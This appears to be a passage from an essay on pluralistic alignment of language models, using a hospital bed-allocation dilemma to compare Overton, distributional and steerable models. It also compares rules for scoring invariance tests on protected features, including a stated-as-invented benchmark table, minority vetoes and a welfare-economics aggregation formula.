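Suppose a hospital has one bed for two patients, one of whom is a caregiver, and 60% of the public say that caregiving must not affect who gets the bed.

An Overton model would explain both views to the doctor. This suits an adviser, and Russo and colleagues argue that people with ambiguous dilemmas benefit from hearing several viewpoints. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to respond this way. But the method needs room for a long answer, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, and explaining both views doesn't settle who gets the bed.

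It also needs a boundary around what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths" of the population agree with it, and they allow further restrictions imposed from above. Thirty per cent of the public is a significant swath, so the view that race may count would qualify unless somebody ruled it out on other grounds. Khurana and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They want models to recognise that some inputs, such as overt hate speech, do not call for a range of perspectives, but they define these as the inputs people are unanimous about.

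A distributional model would let caregiving count in about 40% of its answers and race in about 30%, so which patient got the bed would depend partly on chance. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such a model repeats harmful views in proportion to their popularity, and that its randomness is undesirable where people need tight control over its behaviour. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the population is often undefined, and that inequality shapes the opinions in it. Distributional models are useful for simulating surveys but poorly suited to assigning beds.

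That leaves the steerable model, which could follow the hospital's published rule and give the same verdict each time. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) recommends this kind of pluralism for organisations that differ in their values. It also found that, in one domain, models were about equally accurate in their outputs but scored very differently on how well their decision process matched the organisation's. A hospital's model could therefore usually give the right answer while using details the rule forbids, and an invariance test is one way to detect this.

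Steering still requires somebody to decide which viewpoints a model may adopt, but it gives the shares of raters a more defensible role. When the hospital decides whether caregiving should count, it can consider those shares along with the law and the reasons people give. Once the hospital publishes its rule, a tester can count each flip that breaks the rule as a full error. Patients who disagree can hold the hospital responsible for the rule, which answers part of the complaint about populism.

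### Fixed limits and minority vetoes

Many tests have no such rule to apply, because the tester doesn't know who will use the model. The tester could then decide in advance how to treat legally protected features and use the share of raters for the rest, or let a minority of raters veto a flip. The following benchmark, with 100 pairs of each kind, is invented, but its values of *q* for dependants and survival come from the British ventilator survey.

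| | *q* | Model C's flips | Model D's flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket colour | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Race | 0.7 | 20 | 2 |
| Dependants | 0.41 | 10 | 40 |
| Low chance of survival | 0.21 | 50 | 60 |

Model C often changes its verdict because of race. Model D rarely does, but responds more to dependants. Five rules score them as follows:

| Rule | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| A flip counts if most raters object | 11.0% | 2.0% |
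| Every flip counts by its share | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Race flips count in full, others by their share | 14.0% | 12.6% |
| A flip counts if at least 30% object | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| A flip counts if anyone objects | 20.5% | 26.0% |

Both vetoes give a better score to the model that discriminates by race, although they are meant to protect minorities. This is because they count flips on dependants as fully as race flips, and Model D has many flips on dependants. The rule that lets anyone object also penalises both models for responding to a patient's chance of survival, because 21% of people in the survey said that it should not count. A developer could therefore improve a model's score by making it ignore a patient's chance of survival.

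Counting race in full narrowly reverses the models' order. But with a single average, a developer can still offset racial discrimination by reducing flips on other details. If Model C stopped flipping on dependants and flipped on only 35 of the survival pairs, it would score 11.2% and beat Model D, even though Model C would still have its 20 race flips. A separate limit on race flips would prevent this. If the tester allows a flip rate of at most 5% on race pairs, Model C fails and Model D passes, and the share-weighted rate then applies only to the other details.

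Such a limit protects the listed groups even where most raters are prejudiced against them. It doesn't protect groups that the law leaves out, which differ between countries. The list also has to cover stand-ins for race, such as surnames and postcodes. Some protected features are medically relevant in certain cases, as sex is when a doctor suspects prostate cancer. The tester therefore has to write exceptions, and each one is another judgment that people can dispute.

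A veto protects people whom both the majority and the law overlook, if they are on the panel. But raters can use it only to insist that a detail must not matter. In the ventilator survey, 37% wanted a disability to count in the patient's favour, and a veto would override them on behalf of the 43% who wanted it ignored.

There are also rules between the share and the veto. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a formula from welfare economics that combines people's satisfaction, *j*, into one number:

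*w* = (average of *j*^(1 − *α*))^(1/(1 − *α*))

With *α* = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as *α* grows it gives more weight to the least satisfied. Let *j* be 1 for a rater who accepts a flip and 0 for one who objects, and let the penalty be 1 − *w*. Then, for *α* below 1,

penalty = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

At *α* = 0, the penalty is *q*, as in the share-weighted rate. At *α* = 0.5, it is the probability that at least one of two randomly chosen raters objects. At *α* = 1, a single objector triggers the full penalty. Moving from 0 to 0.5 raises the penalty for a race flip from 0.7 to 0.91, but it also raises the penalty for responding to a low chance of survival from 0.21 to 0.38. The formula uses only the share of raters who object, not their reasons, so no value of *α* can distinguish the two cases on any other basis.

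A tester could limit the veto to people whom the detail affects, for example by counting a flip as a failure if 30% of Roma raters object to a change of verdict based on ethnicity. This gives the decision to those with the most at stake and keeps people with no stake from blocking a relevant detail. It costs more, since the tester has to recruit enough members of each group, and it requires agreement about who is affected. The affected group is fairly clear for ethnicity but not for dependants, because a rule that favours parents also moves patients without children down the queue.
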